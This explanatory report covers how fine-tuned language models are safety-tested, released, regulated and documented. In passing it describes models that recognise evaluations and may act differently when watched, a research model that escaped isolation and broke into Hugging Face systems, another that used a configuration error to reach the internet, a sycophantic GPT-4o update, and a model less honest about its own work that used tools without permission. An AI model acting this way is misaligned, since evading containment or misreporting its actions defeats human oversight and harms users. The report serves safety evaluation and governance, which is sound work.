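Even a coherent model can look safer on one benchmark and less safe on another. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on school maths gave far fewer harmful answers than its starting model on SORRY-Bench, but more on a set of 500 prompts selected for clearly harmful intent. Llama Guard judged both sets, so the disagreement must come from the prompts or from how well Llama Guard handled them. The SafeTune experiment's two benchmarks also disagreed, but they used different scorers, which could have contributed to the difference.

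Changing the judge can also reverse a trend. As training on Alpaca continued, Llama-3.2-1B gave fewer answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful, but more overall that SORRY-Bench's judge labeled as compliant. Both results could be right, because a model can answer an unsafe request without producing anything dangerous. A developer should therefore decide before testing whether a harmless answer to such a request counts as a failure.

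The effect of longer training is unclear for similar reasons. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally got worse during the first two passes through the data and then recovered, but the 150-checkpoint study found no recovery. The two studies used different main judges and training settings, and mostly different data. Developers have no good reason to assume that a few more passes will restore a model's safety, or that stopping early will preserve it.

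### Models that recognise tests

A safety score could also mislead if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which was which. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where chance is 0.5. The newest model in each closed-model family did best. Asking directly probably brings out more recognition than would occur spontaneously, and the researchers did not test whether models change their behaviour as a result.

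Models rarely mention that they have noticed a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models whose internal states partly distinguished benchmark questions from ordinary conversations. At least 93.9% of each model's answers to questions from an honesty benchmark contained no sign that it had recognised a test. Searching answers for remarks about being tested would therefore miss most of this recognition.

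Larger models may recognise tests more easily. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports this trend across 15 models, although the researchers left out the Qwen family, which did not follow it. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

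If both versions of a model recognise a test equally well, comparing them may still be useful, even if both would behave worse in real use. It's a bigger problem if fine-tuning changes how well the model recognises tests. Heidari and colleagues found that the internal signal in two Olmo models grew stronger during supervised fine-tuning, but this was the developer's own large-scale training of a base model, so it doesn't show that a company's much smaller fine-tuning run would have the same effect.

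Kaplan provides some evidence about smaller runs. Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning mentioned being tested for 11% to 15% of questions, both before fine-tuning and after training on medical advice. After training on risky financial advice, the figure was 34%. There was little sign that this distorted the results, because answers to the questions that looked most like tests drifted no less than answers to the others. However, this wouldn't rule out a model deliberately hiding its behaviour. Adding prompts modelled on the product's real traffic is a sensible precaution, though nobody has shown how much it helps.

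### What a report must state

Many published comparisons leave out the information needed to judge them. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For a fine-tuned model, a reader needs the following:

| What to state | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of both models, the training data and the number of training runs | Whether the starting model is the right one, and whether the result might be specific to one run |
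| Number of distinct requests, rewordings and attempts in each category | How much independent evidence there is |
| Temperature, answer length, operator's instructions and reasoning setting | Whether the models ran under the same conditions, and whether users will get those conditions |
| Failures in each category before and after, with the number of prompts that changed in each direction | Whether a paired test supports the claim, and whether the total hides a change |
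| An interval for each difference and the smallest change the test could reliably detect | Whether "no change" means more than "too few prompts" |
| The judge's version and instructions, with human checks of answers from both models | Whether scoring errors changed after fine-tuning |
| Share of incoherent answers, and refusals of harmless requests | Whether the model is safer or merely broken |
| Which comparisons the testers planned before seeing the results | Whether a striking result might be one lucky find among many |

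Developers should also keep every reply, so that they can score both models again if a better judge appears. They can let others check their statistics without publishing harmful text. Kaplan released the score and label for each reply, but offers most of the replies only to researchers who accept conditions on their use.

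## Deciding whether to release

Test results can settle whether to release a fine-tuned model only after someone decides which results would stop the release. A developer can hold the model to a fixed limit, compare it with the starting model, or argue in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI and Microsoft combine these methods, and OpenAI's managers make the final decision about its frontier models. Under the laws on advanced AI models, almost everyone who fine-tunes an existing model is free to choose how to make this decision.

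### A fixed limit

A developer who uses a fixed threshold sets it before testing. For example, a bank might decide to release its support model only if the model obeys planted instructions in fewer than 5% of tests. Setting the threshold early makes it harder to explain away a bad result when the launch date is close, and outsiders can easily check whether the bank kept to it.

A model can meet the limit by chance. If it obeys 8 of 200 planted instructions, its measured failure rate is 4%, below the 5% limit, but the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 8%. To be reasonably sure that the true rate is below 5%, the bank should apply its limit to the top of the interval, which allows at most three failures in 200 tests.

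Laboratories mostly set thresholds for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine companies whose policies include them. Only xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, and most of the others describe the ability in words. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development.

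In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Reaching this level meant Astra needed stronger safeguards, but it did not rule out a release.

Deciding whether a model fits such a description takes judgement. A percentage is easier to check, but nobody knows exactly which score on a hacking test corresponds to a serious attack.

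### A comparison with the starting model

Comparing the two versions is a natural way to catch accidental drift, and can work even if the tests have flaws, as long as the flaws affect both versions equally. The developer has to decide how large a rise in the failure rate to accept, such as 3 percentage points.

The developer needs evidence that the model has not become much worse. Suppose the 95% interval for the change runs from 2 points better to 6 points worse. The difference is not statistically significant, but the model could plausibly be 6 points worse, so it should not pass if the limit is 3 points. If the lack of a significant difference were enough to pass, a developer could get almost any model through by running fewer tests.

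Comparing a fine-tuned model with its starting model is too lenient a test if the starting model is poor. The starting model in the SafeTune loan experiment rarely refused adversarial prompts about fair lending, so a fine-tuned version could have matched it and still been unfit for the job. Small losses can also add up if the developer compares each new version only with the last one. Comparing every version with the original avoids this.

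Laboratories sometimes also compare a model with other companies' products. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools already available, including open-weight models. The Decoder reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

### A written argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of a system. Other safety-critical industries already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because models behave in new ways as they become more capable and are hard to assess as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants.

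A written argument can use facts that no test score contains. The bank might argue that its assistant cannot leak another customer's file because the software only opens the file of the person logged in, and that a planted instruction cannot move money because an employee approves every payment. A reader can challenge each step, for example by asking whether the assistant also reads documents that several customers share. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists other evidence developers could use, including outside research, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents.

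The people who write the argument for releasing a model often want it released, and a long document can make thin evidence look thorough. Someone with no stake in the launch should therefore review the argument.

A fixed limit makes most sense for high-consequence misuse, since a model that was dangerous before fine-tuning should not pass just because fine-tuning left it unchanged. Security failures depend so much on the surrounding product that a developer will usually need a written argument for release as well as test scores.

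### How OpenAI and Microsoft decide

OpenAI described its current process in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. The company had tightened its requirements after a July incident in which a research model escaped its isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) sets out the three stages of this process. OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

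| Stage | Who uses the model | Main checks and protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | No live internet during training; monitoring of all frontier models' activity |
| Internal use | Employees, with access to the internet and company systems | Earlier tests of the model's behaviour and of how easily OpenAI can monitor it; filters against cyber and biological misuse |
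| Public release | Customers and the public | More safety tests, automated attacks and a review of alerts from internal use; outside testers for the most capable models |

Before internal use, OpenAI tests the model for particular failures, such as bypassing security restrictions, and replays records of real programming work to see how it behaves. Internal use then provides evidence from ordinary work. A smaller company could run a similar trial with its own staff, though honest use won't reveal how the model responds to an attacker.

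Evidence of a security problem can also stop work on a model well before release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after one of them exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

A failed test does not automatically block the release of an OpenAI frontier model. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Customers who fine-tuned models on OpenAI's platform, however, could not overrule the platform's automatic check.

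Overruling a test is sometimes justified, for example when a judge model has counted one-letter answers as harmful. But the person who overrules it should not be responsible for meeting the launch date, and should record the reason so that others can check it later.

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated February 2026, Microsoft first screens its most advanced models for general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. Models with frontier-level results get a deeper assessment, in which testers try to bring out a model's full ability, sometimes by fine-tuning it. The testers rate the risk as low, medium, high or critical in five areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attack, advanced autonomy, loss of human control and harmful manipulation.

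Microsoft may release a low- or medium-risk model with suitable safeguards. A high- or critical-risk model needs further review and protections, followed by another assessment. Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment if it cannot reduce the risk enough. The levels are defined by descriptions rather than scores, so choosing the rating involves much of the judgement. Planted instructions and data leaks are not among the five areas. Microsoft handles risks outside those areas through a broader governance programme.

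### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a harmful update to its GPT-4o model partly because its release tests did not measure sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. After further training, the model flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the launch. The model did well on most automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but mainly to track progress. Its researchers were studying problems related to sycophancy, but none of that work had become a release test.

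Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether their unease alone was enough reason to hold back the update, and chose to launch because users had responded well. It completed the rollout on 25 April. Two days later it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

The user trial was badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and believes they probably made the model more agreeable. The trial then measured much the same thing, whether users liked the answers. OpenAI had also tested several changes separately and found each one beneficial, but thinks they may have caused the problem together. A developer who combines several datasets or adapters should therefore test the combination.

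Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts the missing test with OpenAI's public promise of "rigorous measurement" and treats the release as premature. That criticism is fair, though the decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. Testers often have vague doubts about a new model, and a company that acted on all of them would release very little. Still, OpenAI could have delayed the launch briefly and written a test for whatever was bothering the testers.

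OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour, even when the only evidence is indirect or comes from people's impressions. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process.

Nobody attacked GPT-4o, so this was not a security failure in the usual sense. But a developer with no test for planted instructions could likewise release a model that obeys them.

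### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model after it did badly in alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had planned to launch the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

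Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to act without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Both faults could harm the model's own users, and a test that only counted refusals of harmful requests would probably have missed them.

Jain's explanation suggests that OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor. But *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a fixed standard. Outsiders can't tell from these statements how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI would make the same decision about another model with similar results.

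The two cases suggest that OpenAI now gives tests of a model's behaviour more weight than it did in 2025, but they don't show why. The Hugging Face incident had put the company under pressure. OpenAI also expected its next models to be more capable, so it had less to lose by giving up this one. The company acknowledges that its stricter demands for evidence slow down releases.

### What European law requires of modifiers

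The European Commission (2025) published guidelines on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, under the EU's AI Act. Someone who modifies such a model can become a "provider" with legal duties. The guidelines date from 18 July 2025 and are not binding (Paul Weiss, *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*).

A modifier may become a provider by significantly changing the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that the Commission uses computing power as an indicator of such a change. The modifier has to use more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original:

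modification compute > original training compute / 3

Modifiers often don't know how much computing power the original developer used. Freshfields explains that if they can't estimate it, they should use a third of 10²⁵ operations (single calculations) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

A modifier who crosses the threshold is responsible only for the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The threshold does not apply to the original provider. If OpenAI fine-tunes its own model, the result counts as the same model, and OpenAI's existing duties continue no matter how small the change is.

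Those who become providers under the AI Act must run adversarial tests only if their model has systemic risk (Article 55). Other providers mainly have to document the model, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy.

The European Commission does not appear to have changed the one-third figure since 2025. Its *General FAQ* repeats the figure and says it is exceptional for a modifier to become a provider. Enforcement has changed, however, because the AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models.

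Microsoft uses the same fraction for its own testing, and screens a fine-tuned model for dangerous abilities if the fine-tuning took more than a third of the computing power used to train the base model. If a model has already had a deeper assessment, Microsoft also promises to repeat it after any significant fine-tuning that might affect the abilities it tracks. This second rule is more useful for ordinary fine-tuning because it has no numerical limit, and ordinary fine-tuning almost never comes near a third.

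### What three American states require

California, New York and Illinois have laws aimed at the companies that develop the most advanced models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and a frontier developer as someone who has used or intends to use that much computing power. Large developers must publish a safety framework. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

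New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. An auditor could notice that a company had ignored its own release rule, which a published framework alone would not reveal.

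### An ordinary fine-tune under each rule

Suppose an insurer with annual revenue of $50 million fine-tunes an open-weight model to answer customers' letters. The model has 8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The insurer has 5,000 example letters of 500 tokens each and goes through them three times, making 7.5 million tokens in all. These figures are invented but realistic. A common estimate of the computing power is

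operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The original training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and the fine-tuning took about 3.6 × 10¹⁷.

| Rule | What would bring the insurer within it | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, original compute known | More than 2.4 × 10²³ operations | No, the fine-tune is about 670,000 times too small |
| EU guidelines, original compute unknown | More than 3.3 × 10²² operations | No, about 93,000 times too small |
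| California's SB 53 | Using more than 10²⁶ operations | No, about 280 million times too small |
| New York's RAISE Act | Being a large frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Being a large frontier developer | No |

To reach the European threshold, the insurer would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens, which is more than 3 billion letters if it trained on each one three times. A large bank could easily exceed New York's revenue limit, but fine-tuning a small model would not make the bank a frontier developer.

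None of these rules would therefore require the insurer to test its model before using it.

### Whether to exempt small modifiers

The main argument for exempting small modifiers is that the duties would be out of proportion to the risk. Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand letters about insurance claims is unlikely to make it able to design a pathogen, and the original developer is better placed to test for that. One popular model can also have thousands of fine-tuned versions, far more than a regulator could examine. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* noted that many European businesses don't develop their own general-purpose models. Treating them all as providers could discourage them from adapting models to their needs.

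A duty to test would do little to stop people who fine-tune a model to cause harm, since they would probably ignore the duty or lie about the results.

The argument against exempting lightly fine-tuned models is that the computing power used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much it weakens a model's safety. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples could undo most of a model's refusals, but a rule based on computing power would treat that change as trivial. Such a rule may therefore leave no one legally required to test the version that customers use.

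The European threshold also rises with the amount of computation used to train the original model. If a developer used 10²⁶ operations, someone else could add more than 3 × 10²⁵ before crossing it. That is over three times the amount at which the AI Act presumes that a newly trained model poses a systemic risk. Because the threshold is only an indicator, the Commission could still argue that a modification below it significantly changes the model, but its FAQ gives modifiers little reason to expect this.

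Other rules cover part of the gap. The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and, once its requirements for them apply, they must be able to resist outside manipulation. A lender that builds such a system could therefore have to protect it against planted instructions, even though the lender is not the provider of a model. This rule probably wouldn't cover the insurer's letter-writing assistant either.

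The argument for exemption is strong if a small insurer would otherwise have the same duties as a frontier laboratory, but much weaker against a modest requirement, such as running the same short set of misuse and security tests before and after fine-tuning and telling business customers the results. A regulator could base that requirement on what the product does and what data it can access, since neither depends on how much computing power the fine-tuning took.

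## How much testing developers report

The law rarely requires anyone to test a fine-tuned model, so most public evidence of testing comes from the little that developers choose to publish. In 2024, only about half of the leading original releases came with any safety figures. In the largest count of documents for derivatives, which are models fine-tuned from an original release, only about 13% mentioned safety at all, with or without a test. Studies of published testing have not counted security tests separately.

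### Original releases

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) examined the 50 highest-ranked models on LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, as of 25 July 2024. The models came from 29 releases, all by companies. The researchers searched each release's technical report, blog post or model card (a document describing the model, usually published with it) and found quantitative safety results for 16 releases and none for the other 13. GPT-4o, then the strongest model, was one of the 13. OpenAI's launch post mentioned safety measures but gave no figures.

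A release qualified if it reported even one number, and many of the numbers did not come from adversarial tests. Eight releases reported results on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and developers often presented it as a test of ability. Six used a test of social bias, and only three used AnthropicRedTeam, a public set of hostile prompts. Eleven of the 16 releases relied at least partly on private test data. Some of those private tests may have been more demanding, but outsiders couldn't examine or repeat them.

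The largest laboratories now publish much more. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reports that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5 describe attacks by several outside testing organisations, as well as biological and cyber security assessments.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that reporting was also sparse and often superficial across a wider group of developers. The study scored 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders, all gathered between July and October 2025. It covered seven subjects, including bias, harmful content and privacy. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly than developers did. The study left out subjects such as biosecurity, so it doesn't show how much developers report about weapons.

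RAND's review of open-weight models, published on 4 May 2026, applied a much stricter standard. Paskov and colleagues checked 37 families of models released from 2025 to April 2026 against their four proposed approaches. One family met all four, and most met none.

The result shows how far current practice is from what RAND recommends. But the researchers proposed the approaches in the same publication, after the companies had released the models, so the result isn't evidence that 36 developers ignored an agreed standard. It is also consistent with the survey by Casper and colleagues, which found published adversarial fine-tuning tests only for gpt-oss, though Stephen Casper worked on both studies.

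Röttger and colleagues accepted almost any safety figure, and 16 of 29 releases in 2024 qualified. RAND's top category had four separate requirements, and one of 37 families met them in 2026. Because the criteria differ so much, the lower count doesn't mean that reporting has collapsed.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

Developers publish both original models and derivatives on Hugging Face, usually with a model card. Mamirov and colleagues analysed 100 of these cards, for models of many types and sizes, and graded each card's treatment of 11 topics as detailed, mentioned only or absent. About 65% of the cards covered safety evaluation at least briefly, but few described it in depth. The model's architecture and general performance measures each appeared in over 90% of the cards.

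A vague sentence about safety testing would be enough to put a card in the 65%. The paper does not specify whether people or software graded the cards, and its figures combine original models with any derivatives in the sample.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) searched the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models for safety-related words. On 11 January 2026, 498 of the models had a card, and 376 of those cards contained at least one of the words. The researchers put 288 models under information security and 256 under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

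These figures are very weak evidence about testing. The word list for information security includes "capabilities" and "availability", and the list for weapons also includes words beginning with "capabilit". A card that mentions a model's "multilingual capabilities" would therefore count in both categories. Chae and colleagues themselves complain that safety sections often give general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, without explaining how anyone tested it.

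Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between a model's downloads and the number of words about safety and permitted uses in its card. A company choosing a starting model therefore can't assume that a popular one has better safety documentation.

Less popular models may have no model card. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, cites an earlier study in which fewer than half of the models had a card. Developers had filled in the section on risks, limitations and biases in fewer than 20% of the cards.

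### Fine-tuned derivatives

The largest count of derivatives comes from research on repairing fine-tuned models. For *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) collected public fine-tuned versions and adapters of popular open models from Hugging Face to test. They began in January 2026 with derivatives of four small models, then did the same for two larger ones.

The researchers first used a keyword filter to keep model cards with terms related to fine-tuning or safety. They then used a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to answer four yes-or-no questions about whether each remaining card documented the task, the training method, the dataset, and any safety-related intent or measures.

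| Starting models | Derivatives found | Cards kept by the filter | "Yes" on safety | Share of kept cards | Share of all derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters | 2,688 | 1,298 | 147 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,353 | 2,322 | 324 | 14% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 132 | 114 | 12 | 11% | 9% |

Many of the other cards did contain other kinds of information. In the group of small models, the judge found that 82% of the kept cards described the task and 28% described the dataset.

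A model can get a "yes" on safety even if nobody tested it. In their list of models chosen for further study, Han and Takahashi mark one derivative "yes" because its card says the creator removed the model's refusals, and another because its card mentions human oversight. If the judge read the cards the same way, some of the 483 positive answers are for models that people deliberately made less safe.

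The judge may also have made many mistakes, because it is a small model by current standards. If it missed nothing but wrongly answered "yes" for 5% of the cards that documented no safety measures, about 60 of the 147 positive answers for the small models would be wrong. Han and Takahashi read the highest-scoring cards themselves, but to choose models for their experiments, not to correct the counts.

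There could also be errors in the other direction, because the judge may have missed some safety information, and a developer may have published test results in a paper instead of on the card. Even so, the number of derivatives with a published safety test is probably well below 483.

Han and Takahashi's own tests suggest that a safety note is a poor guide to how a model behaves. They compared derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B with Meta's chat version of that model. Aegis-SFT-DPO, which was marked "yes" for its training on content-safety data, scored 14.2 points worse than Meta's chat model on safety and 29.9 points worse on cyber misuse. Vikhr-Instruct, which was marked "no", scored 6.2 points better on safety and 11.6 points better on cyber misuse.

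Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and the comparison may be unfair to Aegis. Its name suggests its creator may have started from the version of Llama without chat training, which scored even worse than Aegis. If so, the safety data may have helped. But a company that saw the safety note and assumed Aegis was at least as safe as Meta's chat model would still have been wrong.

### Tests that nobody reports

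A developer can test a model thoroughly and publish nothing, so counts based on public documents miss some testing, such as the automatic checks that OpenAI and Microsoft run on customers' fine-tuned models.

Developers can also publish only their good results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, calls unreported tests a "file-drawer" risk. For example, a developer might run ten safety tests and publish only the seven the model passed. A count of developers who report testing would include this developer, even though its report would be misleading.

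The format includes questions about whether developers left out any evaluations, what legal or strategic reasons limited publication, and whether the published results come from a different version of the model than the one released. The last question is especially useful for derivatives, because a card copied from the starting model may contain safety results that no longer hold.

The templates that developers fill in may explain some omissions. *EvalCards* (2025), a separate proposal with a similar name, notes that the original model card template has a section for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations. A developer could complete the template without reporting an adversarial test.

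In another part of their study, Mamirov and colleagues had three language models grade the public documentation of 50 models, deciding each grade by majority vote. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The scores measure how fully a developer describes its work, so a developer with weak tests or bad results can still score well. A developer whose model failed every jailbreak test could get full marks for describing the failures in detail.

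Tests for deception are worth 4 of the 100 points in a model's score, and the 50 models together lost 148 of the 200 points available for them. Red-teaming results are worth 1 point, so a developer could leave them out and hardly lower its score.

The counts are therefore better evidence of what customers can find out than of what developers have done. A large laboratory with a safety team may well have unpublished results even if it reports no testing. Someone who uploads an adapter with a two-line description probably has none, though the counts can't confirm this.

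### Counts of security tests

None of these studies gives a separate count of models tested for security failures. Several record something related:

| Study | Closest measure | Why it isn't a count of security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | Any quantitative safety evaluation | Combines security with bias, toxicity and other subjects |
| Reuel and colleagues | A score for privacy, including data leaks and memorisation | Covers only one of the main security failures, and leaves out models fine-tuned for particular uses |
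| Mamirov and colleagues | Scores for jailbreaks, adversarial robustness, cyber risk and privacy | Measures how fully developers describe these subjects, with no separate item for planted instructions, insecure code or hidden triggers |
| Chae and colleagues | Cards with words linked to information security | Counts words that often have nothing to do with security |
| Han and Takahashi | Cards that document any safety intent or measure | Does not separate security from other kinds of safety, or tests from intentions |

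So no one knows what share of public derivatives has been tested for planted instructions, data leaks, insecure code or hidden triggers. The share with published results is probably very small, since so few model cards mention safety.

In a review of earlier research, Appel also found that developers often leave security out of their documentation. Existing documentation standards don't include it, and Appel proposes adding a security section to model cards. This section would help people who want to use the model and would make security tests easier to count.

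### A safety card for each derivative

Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that would accompany every open-weight model, including derivatives. Anyone who fine-tuned a model and published the result would have to update or replace the original card with new evaluations. They could refer to the original card but not copy it word for word.

The template covers which models and data influenced the new model, how its developer trained it to be safe, and how it responds to several kinds of harmful request. It also covers the size of the test set, the date, and who or what judged the answers. Developers of derivatives should check for a loss of safety even after changes that seem minor, at minimum by spot-checking the most important situations.

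Such a card would be clearly better than a general warning, because a reader could see whether anyone had tested the fine-tuned version. But the template makes benchmark results optional, and some of its boxes are ambiguous. For example, a developer ticks one box if the model resists role-play attacks, so an empty box could mean that the model failed or that nobody tested it. The question about leaks of the operator's hidden instructions is better because it includes "not tested" as an answer.

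The template covers security only partly. It has boxes for attempts to override the model's instructions and for leaks of hidden instructions. It also covers requests for malicious code, but that is a test for misuse. It has no box for insecure code written in response to an ordinary request, or for hidden triggers.

Chae and colleagues discuss the objection that developers would present their own models too favourably. They suggest outside audits and checks by the websites that host models, but admit that selective disclosure is a problem for any system based on self-reporting. Another objection is that compulsory disclosure can be costly and often fails to help the people it is meant for. They reply that model cards are for technically skilled readers, who are more likely than ordinary consumers to use the information.

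Their proposal is voluntary, though hosting sites could encourage developers to follow it by giving well-documented models a badge or a higher search ranking. That would do little for models that never appear on such a site. An insurer that keeps its fine-tuned model on its own servers, for example, would have no public card to fill in.

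## How cost, time, staff and incentives limit testing

A developer can fine-tune a small model for a few dollars and then spend many times that on testing it. But for most companies, the price of running tests is probably a smaller obstacle than finding people to write them and act on the results. The evidence on cost is fairly good because researchers have published what they spent. Most evidence about deadlines and pressure inside companies comes from insiders, and claims about incentives rest mainly on argument.

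### Test costs and the price of a small fine-tune

RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a Stanford guide, gives measured costs for two small jobs. It cost under $5 to train Qwen3-8B on 98,000 Reddit posts to identify which forum each came from. Doing the same with GPT-4.1 mini cost $85, including running the model afterwards.

The insurer in the earlier example would pay even less, about $3.30 to train Qwen3-8B on its 7.5 million tokens of data. Thinking Machines' service has charged $0.44 per million tokens to train this model since July, according to *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026).

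Running ready-made tests is also cheap. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) reports spending about $8 to run 192 planted-instruction scenarios on a simulated banking agent that used GPT-4o, and another $2 to run the agent's 48 ordinary tasks without an attack. At that price, testing a model before and after fine-tuning would cost about $20, or about $160 if each test were run eight times. A small model on the insurer's own hardware would probably cost less to run.

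Searching for new attacks costs more than reusing ones already found. The two automated searches in *AutoRISE* (2026) cost $116 in total, and over half of that went on judge models, because three of them scored every answer. Trying the resulting attacks on another model cost $1 to $3. A single search in *AgenticRed* (2026) took five days and cost roughly $500 to $1,000, mostly for renting processors.

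Agents that work through long tasks are the most expensive models to test. Researchers spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), or $1.84 per attempt on average. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running the whole set eight times would have cost about $320,000. It also reports that a single run of GAIA, a test of general assistants, can cost $2,829. In *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through a software engineering benchmark cost over $2,200 with the most expensive of three models. These benchmarks measure ability, but testing an attack that takes an agent equally long to work through should cost about as much.

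Published prices for expert red teams are hard to find. The table assumes a rate of $100 an hour, which is an invented figure.

| Work | Cost | Multiple of the $3.30 fine-tune | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying existing automated attacks on one more model | $1–3 | Less than 1 | Measured |
| Planted-instruction tests, before and after | $20 | 6 | Calculated from measured costs |
| The same tests, eight times | $160 | 48 | Calculated from measured costs |
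| New automated searches for attacks | $116 | 35 | Measured |
| One expert for a 40-hour week | $4,000 | 1,200 | Assumed hourly rate |
| One expensive run of an agent benchmark | $2,829 | 860 | Measured |
| Developing a new biology benchmark | Tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars | Thousands or more | Reported by insiders |

The biology figure comes from SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*. SecureBio, which develops such tests itself, adds that running a finished benchmark on a new model costs a fraction of that amount, while a large enough trial with human participants costs millions.

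The multiples are high partly because this kind of fine-tuning is so cheap. OpenAI charges $100 per hour for reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini, according to its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*, so a ten-hour job would cost $1,000, more than most of the automated tests in the table. For an insurer, $160 is very little, even if it is 48 times the price of the fine-tune.

Costs matter more to a company that maintains many versions of a model. If it fine-tuned a separate adapter for each of a hundred customers, training them all would cost about $330. Running the planted-instruction tests eight times on each adapter and on the starting model would cost about $8,080, and the company would pay most of this again whenever it retrained the adapters.

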